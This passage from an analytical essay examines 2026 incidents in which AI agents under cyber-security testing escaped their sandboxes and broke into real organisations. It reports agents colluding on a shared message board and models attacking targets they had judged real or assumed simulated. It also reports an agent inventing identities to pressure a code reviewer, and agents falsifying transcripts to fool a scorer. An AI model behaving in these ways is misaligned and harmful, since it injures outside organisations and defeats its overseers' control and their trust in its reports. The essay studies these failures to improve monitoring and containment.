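The scale of the cooperation comes closest to real ignorance. Agents divided up the work, assigned each other tasks, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) had listed collusion among AI agents as a danger but hadn't described anything this specific. Whether the cooperation was on the list again depends on how closely an entry has to match the event. A practical test is whether the broad entry would have been enough for prevention. It probably would have been, because a tester who took "agents may communicate" seriously could have given each agent its own copy of the store. By that test, the cooperation was imagined but unquantified.

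*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), a security engineer's analysis, describes the incident as a familiar failure of isolation, in which every agent could reach one shared service that had network access. Horatau is right about how the agents got out. Engineers have assumed for decades that attackers will get through any single barrier, and a second barrier could have limited the damage even if nobody had predicted what the agents would do. His account is weaker on why hundreds of agents worked together.

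### An open connection at a shared tester

After OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, beginning in April. The models used test environments from Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access and, according to Anthropic, neither company knew this.

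Accounts differ on how that happened. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular said it had given the models access "unintentionally". Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that the access was meant to make the tests realistic and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures. In both accounts, the mistake was about a setting that somebody could have checked.

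The models' behaviour should be judged separately, as a case of strict uncertainty. Testers could have asked in advance whether a model would stop on discovering that its target was real, but they had no sound basis for estimating the odds. In all four runs against one company, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted that publishing malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded from weak evidence that it was in a simulation. The software ran on 15 outside systems. A third, newer model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, an interpretation that suits the company but fits the Opus runs poorly.

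According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular traced Meta's case to the same fault as Anthropic's. In OpenAI's case, which was separate from the Hugging Face attack, the models broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional company in the test, much as in one of Anthropic's cases.

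### A judgement that nobody revisited

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access to learn what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs it found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

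AISI had judged the danger of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. This was a misjudged probability, because AISI knew about the danger but its estimate was out of date. The institute also writes that it hadn't anticipated the severity of what it saw, and that deception of this kind had been "largely theoretical" until recently, which means that somebody had already imagined it.

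The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, included an action outside the test's scope. Anthropic's search had found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since AISI included failed attempts and the tasks were different, but the gap is so large that a rate from one set of tests is a poor guide to another. This is indeterminacy in Wynne's sense, because the rate depends on what testers allow and how they set the task.

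AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic had identified its own three incidents, one of them involving Mythos 5, by 24 July but didn't publish them until 30 July. Neither Anthropic's account nor AISI's mentions a warning to AISI between those dates. If there was none, AISI was testing a model without knowing about incidents its developer had just identified.

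### What monitoring and reporting caught

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it announced this on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its models only on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems led its staff to login details that Hugging Face had already cancelled. At AISI, general network monitoring caught the problem within three days. The break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for up to three months, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected them either.

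OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its own search, which found all three cases within two days. A single honest report can therefore help uncover harm at other companies, if they have kept their records and are willing to search them. Chemists similarly re-examine stored samples for newly suspected compounds.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but better monitoring isn't enough on its own, because staff had already received an alert on 27 June, traced it to the right test and let the test run. The new 30-minute limit on checking an alert before pausing may matter more than the better monitoring. OpenAI had also concentrated its earlier monitoring of reasoning on employees' use of coding agents, not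 on research tests.

Outsiders still depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, with an AI-written summary. The monitor helps people count and compare known cases, but it can't include one that a company keeps to itself. Irregular's review of its own role left out the total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

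The law covers only part of this gap. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Its definition includes loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. A break-in that hurts nobody may not count unless it meets another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A reporting rule based on a list of incident types can miss incidents nobody foresaw, just as a risk assessment based on a list of harms can miss unforeseen harms.

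The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to look for root causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. By agreement, METR's inquiry at OpenAI excluded that question and the company's planned remedies, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report wanted a law requiring inquiries with the access and independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes. The METR inquiry is a fair argument for going further in that direction, since even a short, restricted outside inquiry produced a different account of the motive.

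### How quickly developers could stop

AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI's first pause, on 5 July, was much less effective because it ended before anyone understood what had gone wrong. OpenAI fixed the store and restarted its tests two days later, and the agents were back on the internet the day after that.

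The second attempt to switch off the models took several days. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the internal model family behind most of the attack. On 25 July the company stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running. To withdraw a model quickly, a developer needs a complete register of its copies, a precaution that works whatever the harm turns out to be.

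Keys and a trained habit also outlasted the agents that produced them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain control of it. OpenAI had also trained the main model during the weeks when agents could leave notes in the store. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication, which probably made agents more likely to come up with the idea of a message board later. Cleaning the store on 5 July didn't remove that habit from the model. The habit remained after the cleanup, as a persistent chemical would, but a developer can lock the model away.

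These were easy cases for reversibility because the models were in tests and OpenAI had never intended to release the main one, so no hospital or bank had to find a replacement. Withholding a model before release, as OpenAI did with Astra 6.1, is easy for the same reason. According to the OECD entry, Anthropic also halted training for a time, which delays a company's work and costs it money but disrupts few outsiders. These cases do not show how quickly a developer could withdraw a model that millions of people use for their work, which is the situation Collingridge worried about. Stopping the agents also could not recall the data they had already copied.

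### Shared testers, shared habits and one useful exception

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, but all three used the same tester, Irregular. Their safety programmes looked separate from the outside, yet a fault at Irregular could affect them all. This shared hazard weakens the insurance that diversity provides. Sharing a tester also has an advantage, because a fault found by one client can help the tester find others. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during tests. A common standard would help careless testers most, but every tester that followed it would share any gap in it.

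Testers also used similar methods. AISI says that giving models internet access and switching off developers' filters had been common practice in the field, so using a different tester wouldn't necessarily have avoided the danger. At OpenAI, most of the activity came from a single model. Of 533 agents on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. Hundreds of agents running on a few closely related models are more like one technology that holds the whole market than like hundreds of independent technologies.

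Diversity among AI models did help the victim, Hugging Face. When its staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading Western models refused to help because their filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines to analyse about 17,600 recorded events. Having several Western suppliers had given little protection because their models had similar filters. GLM 5.2 differed from those models in that anyone could download it.

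Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on, cited the episode when it launched an alliance to promote open models for cyber defence. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) also reports the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that in some cases open access may help attackers at least as much as defenders. One incident can't settle that question, but it does support the narrower precaution that defenders should arrange access to a model that will work for them before they need it. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for defenders.

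### Where chemicals are a poor guide

TBT took years to wipe out snails, and the anglers' count of midges would need at least two summers to show a decline. The agents moved much faster. More than 50 of them found the main board within hours of the first message on it. Early in the morning of 11 July, they discovered a weakness at Hugging Face, and that afternoon they were running their own code on its servers. A regulator who reviews annual figures can still notice slow effects of AI on its users, but she can't respond in time to an attack like this one.

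Agents can also pass on what they learn. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. A test with 100 agents then has about a 1% chance of at least one escape, while a test with 20,000 has about an 86% chance. On average, two of the 20,000 will escape if the agents are isolated, but if they can communicate, the first to escape can tell all the others how. A safe trial with a few agents is therefore weak evidence that a large one will be safe.

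The largest difference is that a model's behaviour depends on whether it treats a situation as a test. As well as recognising tests, models can mistake real situations for them, as in the Anthropic cases, where they treated real companies as part of an exercise. AISI still can't say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Agents may also interfere with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. These were small attempts aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people, but the investigators couldn't rule out having missed larger ones.

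AI is in one way easier to study than a chemical such as a CFC, because developers can read much of what a model writes while it works. After July, OpenAI searched millions of records to trace when the bad behavior had developed, using the incident as a guide to what to look for.
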